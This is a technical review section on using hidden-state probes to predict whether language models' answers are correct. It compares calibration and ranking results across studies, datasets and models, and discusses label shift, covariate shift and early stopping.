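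Zhang and colleagues also applied each probe to the other question sets, including KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. The table shows AUROC followed by ECE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
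| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

The GSM8K and MATH probes were almost interchangeable. On AIME, the KnowLogic probe ranked answers as well as a probe trained on AIME (0.80), but it had the highest ECE in the table, probably because fewer of the answers were correct. The precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report for AIME imply that about 12% of the test answers were right, compared with 44% of the KnowLogic training answers. A lower intercept could have corrected much of the resulting overconfidence.

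### Stopping at a confident answer

If an intermediate answer is probably right, the model could stop there and save the remaining tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested this on R1-Distill-Llama-8B's MATH traces by accepting the first intermediate answer whose score passed a threshold. Accuracy with full traces was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.90 saved 19% of the tokens without changing accuracy. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24% but lowered accuracy to 88.2%, or about two fewer correct answers in 500.

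Using the probe to decide when to stop led to the right answer 87.4% of the time. A rule that always stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers used about the same number of tokens and was right 82.5% of the time. The fixed rule is a weak baseline because it stops at the same point on easy and hard problems. Stopping once the same answer has appeared twice in a row would be a stricter comparison.

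The test was also a simulation on finished traces in which Gemini had already located the answers, whereas a live system would have to find the end of each chunk itself. The savings do show that much of the model's checking on these problems was unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the model has information about correctness but doesn't use it efficiently. That is harder to establish, because the model might use the information to choose among its answers and still have learned to keep checking.

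They also read hidden states partway through a chunk, before its answer. A tenth of the way in, the probe's accuracy was about 65%, compared with its peak of 79%. Always guessing "correct" would have done at least as well, since roughly 70% of the test answers were right. Except in the first chunk, these readings also come after an earlier answer to the same problem, which the next answer may repeat.

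### The comparison with a non-reasoning Llama

Zhang and colleagues fitted another probe to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model that shares a base model with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. On MATH, this probe had a much lower AUROC and a higher ECE than the one for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They suggest that training on long reasoning traces may strengthen a model's ability to check its own answers.

The comparison can't establish this. The non-reasoning model writes one short solution, so the researchers treated each whole output as one chunk. Its probe therefore had about 1,000 training examples, compared with 6,259 for the reasoning model's probe, although both took 4,096 activations as input. The researchers also tested the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone, which made the tests more similar but left the difference in training data.

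Other results from a non-reasoning Llama are much stronger. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) sampled 5,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B for each question set. They trained boosted decision trees on hidden states from five layers and the last 16 tokens. AUROC was 0.88 on MATH-500 and 0.86 on GSM8K, compared with 0.67 and 0.78 for a score computed from token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used a different classifier, number of examples and labels, so the two studies can't be used to rank the models, but the Llama results show that a strong signal doesn't require long reasoning traces.

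A classifier's AUROC can also depend on the sampling temperature of the test answers. Piotrowski and colleagues trained classifiers on GSM8K answers sampled at a temperature of 1.1. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.79 on new answers generated at temperature 0 and 0.91 on answers generated at 1.1, perhaps because high temperatures produce mistakes that are easier to detect.

### Reading the state between trace and answer

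In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied factual questions rather than mathematics. They trained a logistic regression on hidden states at the last token before the final answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. They then tested it on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, with ten traces per question. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B. The last two columns give the ECE of a constant score, which is the gap between that score and accuracy.

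| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | ECE of a constant 73% | ECE of a constant 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

On SimpleQA, the model got only 6.6% of the answers right, so any confidence score that stays near zero has a low ECE. The probe's ECE of 0.075 was no better than that of a constant 0%. This is evidence that the probe gave mostly low probabilities, but not that it could identify the few right answers. Low accuracy also leaves far more room for overconfidence than for underconfidence. The model's stated confidence averaged about 73%, which resulted in an ECE of 0.661.

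The probe's low scores on SimpleQA are still informative because Xi and colleagues trained it only on TriviaQA, where most answers were right. A probe that had learned only TriviaQA's accuracy would have had an ECE of 0.66 on SimpleQA, so something in the hidden state must have lowered the scores on the harder questions. The results on EntityQuestions are clearer because the probe was well calibrated at a model accuracy of 27% and also ranked answers better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.913 against 0.812).

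On TriviaQA, isotonic regression lowered the ECE of the stated confidence scores to 0.013, slightly below the probe's, so comparing the probe with the raw scores overstates its advantage there. On the other three sets, the stated scores still had an average ECE of 0.274 after isotonic regression and 0.294 after Platt scaling, while the probe averaged 0.056. The probe's main advantage was therefore that its probabilities stayed better calibrated on new sets of factual questions.

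Xi and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to surface features: stated confidence, trace length, token probability and the number of hesitations. Its AUROC was 0.858 on TriviaQA but 0.697 on the other sets, slightly below the 0.715 for stated confidence alone. The weights it learned on one set of questions apparently fit the others poorly.

### Known questions or right answers

The probe's within-question AUROC, which is not affected by differences in difficulty between questions, was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B, the study's second model. If a model answers a question correctly in six of ten traces, there are 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With an AUROC of 0.65, the probe would score the right answer higher in about 16 of those pairs, compared with 12 by chance.

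On every question set, AUROC over all traces was higher than within-question AUROC, by 0.07 to 0.24. The probe was therefore better at identifying questions the model tended to answer correctly than at telling correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score from several samples was about as accurate as a majority vote, and far less accurate than a perfect selector.

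Consistent mistakes were especially hard to detect. Xi and colleagues fitted a new probe for MMLU and gave Qwen3-14B each question with its options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong option every time, the probe still gave those answers an average score of 0.67. Such a probe may score a model's firmly held false beliefs much like its knowledge.

### Training a model to state the probe's score

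Most users of a deployed model can't read its hidden states, so Xi and colleagues used the probe to create training data from which the model could learn to state a similar score in text. They sampled 20 traces for each TriviaQA question and scored each one with the probe. They then replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score, both in the trace and after the final answer.

In one trace, Qwen3-14B answered with a confidence of 85 that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer is Glasgow. The probe scored Qwen's answer 0.665, so the researchers changed both confidence numbers in the trace to 66 and left the reasoning and the wrong answer unchanged. Another language model rejected traces whose wording didn't fit the new number, such as "definitely true" next to a score of 35. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B's base model on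 10,000 of the edited traces.

The table compares this method with several alternatives. A newly trained model states the scores in every row except the first two.

| Source of the score | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other three sets | AUROC, other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original model, isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
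| Trained on the original scores | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Trained on the share of right answers per question | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Trained on the probe's score for each answer | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the probe's mean score for each question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |

Fine-tuning on the original scores changed little, so the improvement came from the new scores. The probe's mean score for each question worked slightly better than its separate scores for each answer. This fits the within-question result, because averaging removes the weak differences between answers and keeps the stronger signal about the question.

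The share of right answers was a worse training target than the probe's scores, which is surprising because that share estimates the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely. Xi and colleagues investigated by mixing the two targets. When they kept the probe's ranking of the traces but used the accuracy labels' numerical values, ECE on the other three sets was 0.145. With the accuracy labels' ranking and the probe's values, it was 0.233, so the ranking mattered more than the values. They suggest that the model can learn the probe's ranking because it comes from the model's own hidden state, while some differences in measured accuracy are not reflected in that state and can only be memorised.

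ConfTuner, an existing method that trains the final score directly on correctness, ranked answers best on the other three sets. But among responses that also gave a confidence in the trace, its final score differed from that number by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% with the edited traces.

When Xi and colleagues applied the TriviaQA probe to the mathematics problems in MATH-500, it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated.

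### How early correctness becomes readable

The probes described so far read a hidden state from a point where the reasoning trace usually already contains an answer. Probing earlier states can show whether the signal depends on that answer, or on any reasoning at all.

In some tasks, the information a probe uses is already in the hidden state at the end of the prompt. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events from articles in its prompt. A probe that read the hidden state before any reasoning had an AUROC of about 0.76, and the probe they chose for their main test, which read the state late in the response, had an AUROC of 0.756. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the answer the model gave without reasoning matched its most common answer with reasoning on 67% of questions. Reasoning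 raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

Much of the signal could therefore come from the question and the articles. The model answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when the articles mentioned the correct answer, but only 26% to 33% when they did not. A probe could predict success fairly well by detecting whether the articles point to a clear answer.

Stated confidence ranked the forecasts as well as the late probe did, with an AUROC of 0.758, but its ECE was higher (0.093 against 0.044). Rescaling the stated scores might have closed that gap. In GLM-4.5-Air, which had no special training in forecasting, the hidden-state probe ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.783 against 0.691). The difference remained after Sarfati and colleagues removed traces that mentioned a probability partway through.

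Hidden states can also reflect evidence that the trace doesn't mention. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompt and found 460 cases in which the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of these, the wording of the trace changed no more than it would between two samples from the same prompt. A probe's score still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of those 107.

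In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) used logistic regression on Qwen3-8B's hidden states to predict whether its final answers to mathematics problems would be correct. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84. The best baseline using token entropy and length had an AUROC of 0.59 a few tokens later. David interprets the result as an early self-assessment by the model.

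Four tokens contain almost no reasoning, so the probe may be predicting correctness from the problem's difficulty. Half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard, with accuracies of 85.1% and 32.1%. A score that only distinguished the two groups would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe's AUROC was 0.77 among easy problems and 0.72 among hard ones, so it detected more than which group a problem belonged to. Difficulty could still explain this, because it also varies within each group.

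The limit of 512 tokens per response is another problem. About 620 answers were wrong, and 566 traces were unfinished at the limit. If David counted unfinished traces as wrong, they could account for most of the errors. The probe may then have predicted mainly how long the model would need rather than whether it would eventually find the right answer.

### Two answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, designed a stricter test using synthetic logic puzzles and a looped model, which runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin first found that 56% of one set of answers stated the correct conclusion before the line meant for the final answer. A probe that reads the text up to that line can therefore check an answer the model has already given.

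To avoid this, Kirin used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded responses that had stated an answer by then. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, Kirin added features of the question to the baseline, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.681, and the probe had 0.683. Combining the baseline with the probe gave 0.734. The gain of 0.053 over the baseline has a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so it is unclear whether the hidden states added anything across questions.

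In 73 pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. Because both answers in each pair are to the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain this result.

The probe seems to have detected haste. The wrong answer reached a conclusion first in 78% of all such pairs, and the probe chose correctly in 76% of those but in only 52% of the others. The clues were also visible in the text, since a simple classifier that counted words in the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, choosing correctly in 75% of the 73 pairs.

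Kirin found no clear effect elsewhere. On GSM8K, the probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs, and in a related looped model it did so in 57% of 102 pairs. Both results are compatible with chance. Token limits can also strongly affect labels. On GSM8K, 60.6% of the looped model's answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while 94.2% of its readable answers were correct with a limit of 448.

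Probing after each loop shows when information appears during the processing of a single token. Kirin did this on another task, in which a probe ranked finished candidate answers. At layer 8, the probe's first choice was among the best candidates 40% of the time after the first loop, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% by chance. A probe trained on the last loop worked nearly as well on the first loop as a probe trained on the first loop itself, so the information seems to grow stronger along much the same direction rather than change form.

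### Length, difficulty and the wording of the trace

The largest test of these explanations used 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on hard mathematics problems. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to read the hidden states of all the steps in a trace. The table shows how well each method predicted whether the final answer was correct.

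| Method | AUROC, 4B | AUROC, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, after removing the effects of length, difficulty and answer type | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Boosted trees on eleven features of the text | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The transformer beat the logistic regression by 0.06 to 0.07, but the regression used only text features, such as how often steps in the trace are checked or abandoned. The result therefore doesn't show that a transformer works better than logistic regression on hidden states. Boosted trees closed about 40% to 50% of the gap using the same text features. The transformer's advantage over the trees, 0.03 to 0.04, was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 that Subhnil and colleagues had required in advance as evidence that a probe used information in the hidden states.

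In this study and in David's, controlling for difficulty removed roughly a fifth to a third of the probe's AUROC above chance. Neither control was complete, since the model can still be more likely to solve one problem than another with the same difficulty rating. Comparing answers to the same question is the only complete control, and the evidence from such comparisons is Xi and colleagues' AUROCs of about 0.65 and Kirin's result on logic puzzles. Hidden states contain some information about whether a particular line of reasoning will succeed, but a careful reader may be able to get much of it from the trace.

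Subhnil and colleagues also asked which mistakes a probe detects. They restarted each wrong trace from many points and recorded how often the new continuations reached the right answer. A right answer remained possible throughout some traces, while in others the chance of recovery disappeared at a particular step. With a cutoff of 0.5, the 8B model's probe failed to flag 47% of the recoverable traces and 81% of the traces that became unrecoverable.

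High miss rates result partly from the 50% cutoff. About 83% of the 8B model's answers were right, so a calibrated probe assigns an answer a probability below 50% only when the evidence against it is strong. The difference between the two kinds of mistake is more informative. At 8B, a difference of 12.5 percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the model's initial chance of success. But another probe, trained on the success rates of the continuations, ranked the two kinds in the opposite order, so the order depends on how the probe is trained and is not a fixed property of the hidden states.

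Finding the fatal step was harder still. Subhnil and colleagues trained probes on the 4B model's hidden states to predict where the fatal step occurs, and compared them with a rule that always picks a step at the same relative position in the trace. The rule came within two steps of the correct one in 46.9% of cases and the probes in 46.3%. None of the ten probes beat the rule, although averaging five of them improved on it by 2.6 points in one of two versions. A data-processing error may have weakened the probes, because for about half of the traces the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step.

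## Whether a fitted probe still works on new questions, tasks and models

Whether a probe is calibrated depends on the questions it is tested on. Suppose a probe gives a score of 0.8 to 100 answers about geography and 100 answers about tax law. If 80 of the geography answers are right but only 50 of the tax law answers are, the probe is calibrated on geography and overconfident on tax law. Likewise, Shen's thresholds from science questions let through too many errors on TruthfulQA, and Xi and colleagues' trivia probe lost its calibration on mathematics.

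The model's overall accuracy, the mix of questions, and the probability that an answer with a given score is correct can all change between the fitting data and new data, and each change needs a different correction.

### When only the accuracy changes

Bayes' rule splits the odds that an answer with score s is right into two factors:

P(right | s) / P(wrong | s) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)]

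The first factor is the overall odds of a right answer. The second compares how often right and wrong answers receive the score s. If only the overall accuracy changes, the second factor stays the same, and taking logarithms gives

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + logit(new accuracy) − logit(old accuracy)

The adjustment is the same for every score, so it changes the intercept but not the slope. If accuracy falls from 70% to 30%, the adjustment is the new log-odds minus the old, −0.85 − 0.85, or about −1.69. A predicted probability of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.39, which the adjustment lowers to −0.31, so the corrected probability is about 0.42.

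The table shows the same case with 1,000 answers before the change and 1,000 after it. In both sets, 60% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones have the higher score.

| | Answers scored 0.80 | Right | Answers scored 0.59 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old questions, 70% right overall | 525 | 420 (80%) | 475 | 280 (59%) |
| New questions, 30% right overall | 425 | 180 (42%) | 575 | 120 (21%) |

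Without the correction, the ECE on the new questions is 0.38. AUROC is 0.625 in both sets.

The correction assumes that the distribution of scores among right answers and the distribution among wrong answers are both unchanged, which statisticians call label shift. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, consider this reasonable for many medical predictions, because a disease produces much the same symptoms however common it is. That reason doesn't apply to language models, whose right answers may get lower scores on hard questions than on easy ones. The assumption does hold for random resampling, so the correction can undo the resulting shift in the intercept.

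The old probabilities also have to be calibrated on the old questions. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) says modern neural networks do not meet this condition without a further correction. Adjusting the probabilities also requires an estimate of the new accuracy. If 30 of 100 newly graded answers are right, the 95% interval for accuracy is about 21% to 39%, and across that interval the corrected value of a predicted 0.80 ranges from 0.31 to 0.52.

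### When the questions or the meaning of the score change

Accuracy can also fall from 70% to 30% without making the probe's probabilities wrong. Suppose the model answers 90% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones correctly, and the probe gives those answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. With 500 easy questions and 200 hard ones, the model gets 490 of 700 right, or 70%. With 100 easy and 600 hard, it gets 210 right, or 30%. The probe is calibrated on both sets, so the intercept correction would wrongly lower 0.9 to 0.62 and 0.2 to 0.04.

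This is covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the chance of a right answer for each input does not. In *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, Tasche (2025) calls it rather benign in principle for that reason. He also shows that knowing the new accuracy is not enough to choose a correction, because many different corrections produce the same average predicted probability.

Two checks help tell these two cases apart. The first compares the probe's average uncorrected prediction with the new accuracy of 0.30. The average is 0.68 in the label-shift example and exactly 0.30 in the easy-and-hard example. The second checks whether AUROC has changed. Label shift leaves AUROC unchanged, so, as Tasche points out, a change in AUROC rules out label shift. In the easy-and-hard example, AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.70 even though every probability is still accurate, so a lower AUROC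 on new data doesn't always mean that the probe has stopped working.

If the relationship between score and correctness has changed, neither approach is enough. Answers scored 0.9 might be right 90% of the time on trivia but 50% of the time on law, and the gap might be different at 0.6. Detecting this requires newly graded answers. If higher-scored answers are still more likely to be right, the probe may need only a new slope and intercept. If the scores rank right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, the probe needs new weights.

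### A direction learned from trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested how well a ranking learned from trivia works on other questions. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and read the hidden state at the last token of each question, before the model had written any of its answer. Like Cho and colleagues, they used class averages, here for the TriviaQA questions that the model went on to get right and those it got wrong. The score of a new question is

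score = (h − m) · w / |w|

where h is the hidden state, w is the difference between the averages, and m is the midpoint between them. This score is a position along a direction and not a fitted probability, so the study's AUROCs show ranking but not calibration.

The table shows AUROCs for the direction learned from TriviaQA. The questions in the other sets cover notable people's years of birth, which country a city is in, which country won an Olympic event, simple calculations, and GSM8K word problems.

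| Model | TriviaQA | People | Cities | Medals | Calculations | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.680 | 0.858 | 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.586 | 0.837 | 0.601 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.638 | 0.847 | 0.552 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.645 | 0.782 | 0.579 |
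| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.670 | 0.844 | 0.578 |

The direction worked on the other factual sets, though only weakly on medals for some models. As a text-only control, the researchers trained a logistic regression on question embeddings. It ranked TriviaQA questions better than the direction did for five of the six models, but on cities it reached only 0.66 to 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.88 for the direction. The hidden states therefore contained information that generalized better to new subjects than the question's topic and wording did.

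The paper says that the direction beat the baselines on every new set except GSM8K, but its results contain two other exceptions. The text classifier did better on medals for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.622), and stated confidence did better on calculations for Llama 3.3 70B (0.913). Some of the direction's success may also come from predicting which questions some models would answer with "I don't know". The researchers counted these replies as wrong, and the questions tended to have the lowest scores.

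The direction was already useful when learned from 160 TriviaQA questions, and 2,560 gave about the same AUROC as all 48,540. More data did not help on GSM8K, where AUROC stayed near chance.

The trivia direction may fail on GSM8K because the problems take several steps, and the hidden state at the end of the question comes before any of them. This is likelier than the suggestion by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues that factual and arithmetic correctness may lie along different directions, since the trivia direction had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86 on simple calculations. The models also solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, probably because the prompt led them to answer without written working. But low accuracy alone can't explain the failure, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right more often on GSM8K (44%) than on medals (33%), yet the direction ranked its GSM8K questions less well.

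The score could rank questions well on a new dataset even when the threshold chosen on TriviaQA failed there. The researchers used this threshold to turn the score into a yes-or-no prediction. For Ministral 8B on cities, the score had an AUROC of 0.840, but the prediction was right only 50% of the time, in a measure that seems to weight right and wrong answers equally. An AUROC that high means some other threshold would have reached at least 71%.

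### One answer or a success rate

A score read before the model answers is the same for every reply to a question, so it can only estimate the model's success rate on that question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, use "capability calibration" for a score's agreement with this success rate and "response calibration" for its agreement with the correctness of a single reply. A system that decides in advance which model to use, or how many attempts to make, needs capability calibration, while software that accepts or rejects a finished answer needs response calibration.

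The two are linked by a simple identity. If μ is the success rate on a question and s is the score, the expected Brier score for one sampled reply is

(s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The last term is the randomness of the reply, which no question-level score can remove. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, a score of 0.6 has no capability error, but its expected Brier score on a single reply is still 0.24.

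A score equal to the success rate is calibrated under both definitions, although Yang and colleagues present the two targets as fundamentally different. The ideal response score differs from the success rate because it also separates right from wrong replies to the same question. For scores read before the answer, μ(1 − μ) is the same for every method, so with enough questions, single replies and success rates give the same ranking of methods, and using success rates mainly reduces noise.

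Linear probes were trained for three models to predict the success rate on each question, measured over 100 sampled answers. The probes read the activations at the last token of the question, averaged over all layers. The table shows the mean squared difference between the probe's score and the success rate for gpt-oss-20b on other question sets. The model's accuracy on each set is in the heading.

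| Trained on | TriviaQA (65%) | SimpleQA (4%) | GSM8K (96%) | MATH-500 (96%) | MMLU (84%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.103 | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.107 |
| SimpleQA | 0.569 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.728 |
| GSM8K | 0.257 | 0.863 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.133 |
| TriviaQA and GSM8K | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

The largest errors occur mostly because the predicted probabilities are too high or too low overall. The probe trained on SimpleQA had an error of 0.853 on GSM8K, where always predicting 4% would give an error of at least 0.84. It had learned that the model is almost always wrong on SimpleQA, and it kept predicting this on GSM8K, where the model is almost always right. A probe trained on a set with so few right answers has little chance to learn anything else.

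The trivia probe did much better. Always predicting 65% on GSM8K would give an error of at least 0.09, so the probe's error of 0.027 means that it raised its probabilities on the easier questions. Results were worse for some other models. For Qwen3-8B, the trivia probe had an error of 0.241 on GSM8K, while always predicting the model's trivia accuracy of 60% would give at most 0.17. For Olmo-3-7B, the error was 0.138, which is better than a constant prediction but well above the 0.036 of a probe trained on GSM8K.

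Probes trained on a mix of trivia and GSM8K questions worked on both. Yang and colleagues say that mixing also tends to help on related sets such as MATH, but on MATH-500 the mixed probe did worse than either probe trained on a single set for two of the three models. They report no ranking measure for these transfers, so we can't tell how many of the failures a new intercept would fix.

### Probes designed to ignore shortcuts

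A probe may fail on new data because it has learned a shortcut, such as answer length, that predicts correctness only in the training set. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by changing the label. They sampled answers from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and added the word "True" or "False" after each one. The probe predicts whether the added word fits, so "True" after a right answer and "False" after a wrong one are both labeled 1. With equal numbers of all four combinations, neither the answer nor the added word alone predicts the label.

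The researchers trained only on TriviaQA and tested on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA covers obscure people and things. The table shows AUROCs. The last column is for a network trained in the usual way, on right and wrong answers without the added word.

| Model and test set | Network, added word | Best linear probe, added word | Network, usual labels |
|---|---|---|---|
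| Gemma 2 2B, TriviaQA | 0.759 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.703 | 0.654 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PopQA | 0.653 | 0.558 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.610 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.694 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.661 | 0.642 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.632 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.671 | 0.607 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.672 | 0.585 |

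For Gemma and Llama, probes trained on the usual labels did better than those trained on the new labels on TriviaQA but worse on both new sets, as expected if they had relied on shortcuts. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the new labels may not have caused the difference. Qwen on PopQA was the exception to the general pattern, because all three linear probes outperformed the network. PopQA's labels are less reliable because models often asked which person or thing a question meant, and the grader marked these replies wrong.

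The balancing still leaves shortcuts that a non-linear probe could use. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long ones are wrong. A network could predict that the added word fits when it is "True" after a short answer or "False" after a long one. It would be right 70% of the time, though neither length nor the added word is informative alone. A linear probe can't combine two separate features in this way. So the network's advantage could come from reading correctness better or from using a shortcut unavailable to the linear probes. Bhandari and colleagues mention this possibility among their limitations.

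They also measured how many dimensions it takes to capture the signal. In Gemma, the 64 directions with the most variation kept 85% of the network's above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. With 16 directions, the PopQA result was no longer distinguishable from chance. This qualifies Cho and colleagues' finding that a handful of dimensions is enough, because the few dimensions that work on the training questions may leave out information a probe needs for unfamiliar ones.

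### Learning from other models' answers

Hidden states differ in meaning and often in length between models, so a hidden-state probe generally works only on the model it was fitted to. A predictor that takes text as input does not have this limit. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models. The fine-tuned model takes the question, the answering model's name and the answer as input, and its score is the probability that it replies "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct.

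The table compares this general predictor, trained on MMLU, with specific ones trained on the model or question set in the test.

| Test | AUROC, specific | AUROC, general | ECE, specific | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.876 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| New model, Qwen3-32B | 0.876 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| New questions, TriviaQA | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.023 | 0.105 |
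| New questions, after recalibration | 0.895 | 0.896 | 0.023 | 0.031 |

On two models not used to train it, the general predictor ranked answers at least as well as the specific predictors and was about as well calibrated. On new questions, ranking remained just as good, but calibration got worse. Recalibrating with 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 graded answers, removed most of the calibration error. The correction was a flexible curve called a spline, so the result doesn't show whether a new intercept alone would have been enough.

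The predictor seems to rely more on knowledge of the subject than on each model's record. In a version given only the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847.

Xiao and colleagues also conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. When they trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to judge answers, Qwen judged both its own answers and Llama's more accurately than Llama did. The two models were about equally accurate at predicting, without seeing the answers, whether Llama would be right (77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen). This second comparison is weak evidence because Llama was right on 78.3% of MMLU questions, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate.

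This conclusion seems to conflict with the result for the trivia direction, which used a model's own activations and beat a text classifier on new subjects. But that classifier was a logistic regression on an embedding, whereas Xiao and colleagues used whole language models that can work out whether an answer is true. On familiar questions, even the simple classifier usually beat the direction. A model's own activations may therefore be most useful when the questions are new and the external predictor is weak. A direct test would compare a hidden-state probe with a general predictor on the same new questions.

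### Task, difficulty and probe design

Differences in difficulty explain many of the calibration failures but not all of the ranking failures. The worst errors Yang and colleagues found were between sets on which the model's accuracy differed by more than 90 percentage points, and the general predictor needed only recalibration on TriviaQA. But difficulty doesn't explain why the trivia direction's ranking was close to chance on GSM8K.

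The two studies also gave GSM8K to models under different conditions. Yang and colleagues' models solved 93% to 96% of the problems, while those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues solved 11% to 44%. The results don't conflict directly, because the test was much easier for the first set of models. The position where a probe reads the hidden state may matter too. Xi and colleagues' trivia probe, which read the state after the reasoning trace, still ranked answers to mathematics problems usefully. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that half of the best difficulty probes for programming problems read the final token, while those for mathematics were spread more evenly over the last few. A position chosen for one task may therefore work poorly for another.

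Whether non-linear probes are better seems to depend on the label and the amount of data. Kale's small networks, trained on only 600 answers, had a higher ECE than logistic regression. Bhandari and colleagues used between 640,000 and 1.2 million examples and a label that is easier to predict by combining two features. With ordinary labels, Yang and colleagues found no difference between linear probes and two-layer networks.

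Neural networks may outperform linear probes when a model reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), networks improved little on linear probes when models answered in the standard way. With gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, a network predicted whether a majority vote of five answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.64 for a linear probe. But when the target was the success rate, networks lost more accuracy than linear probes at high effort, so a more flexible probe does not always help with long reasoning.
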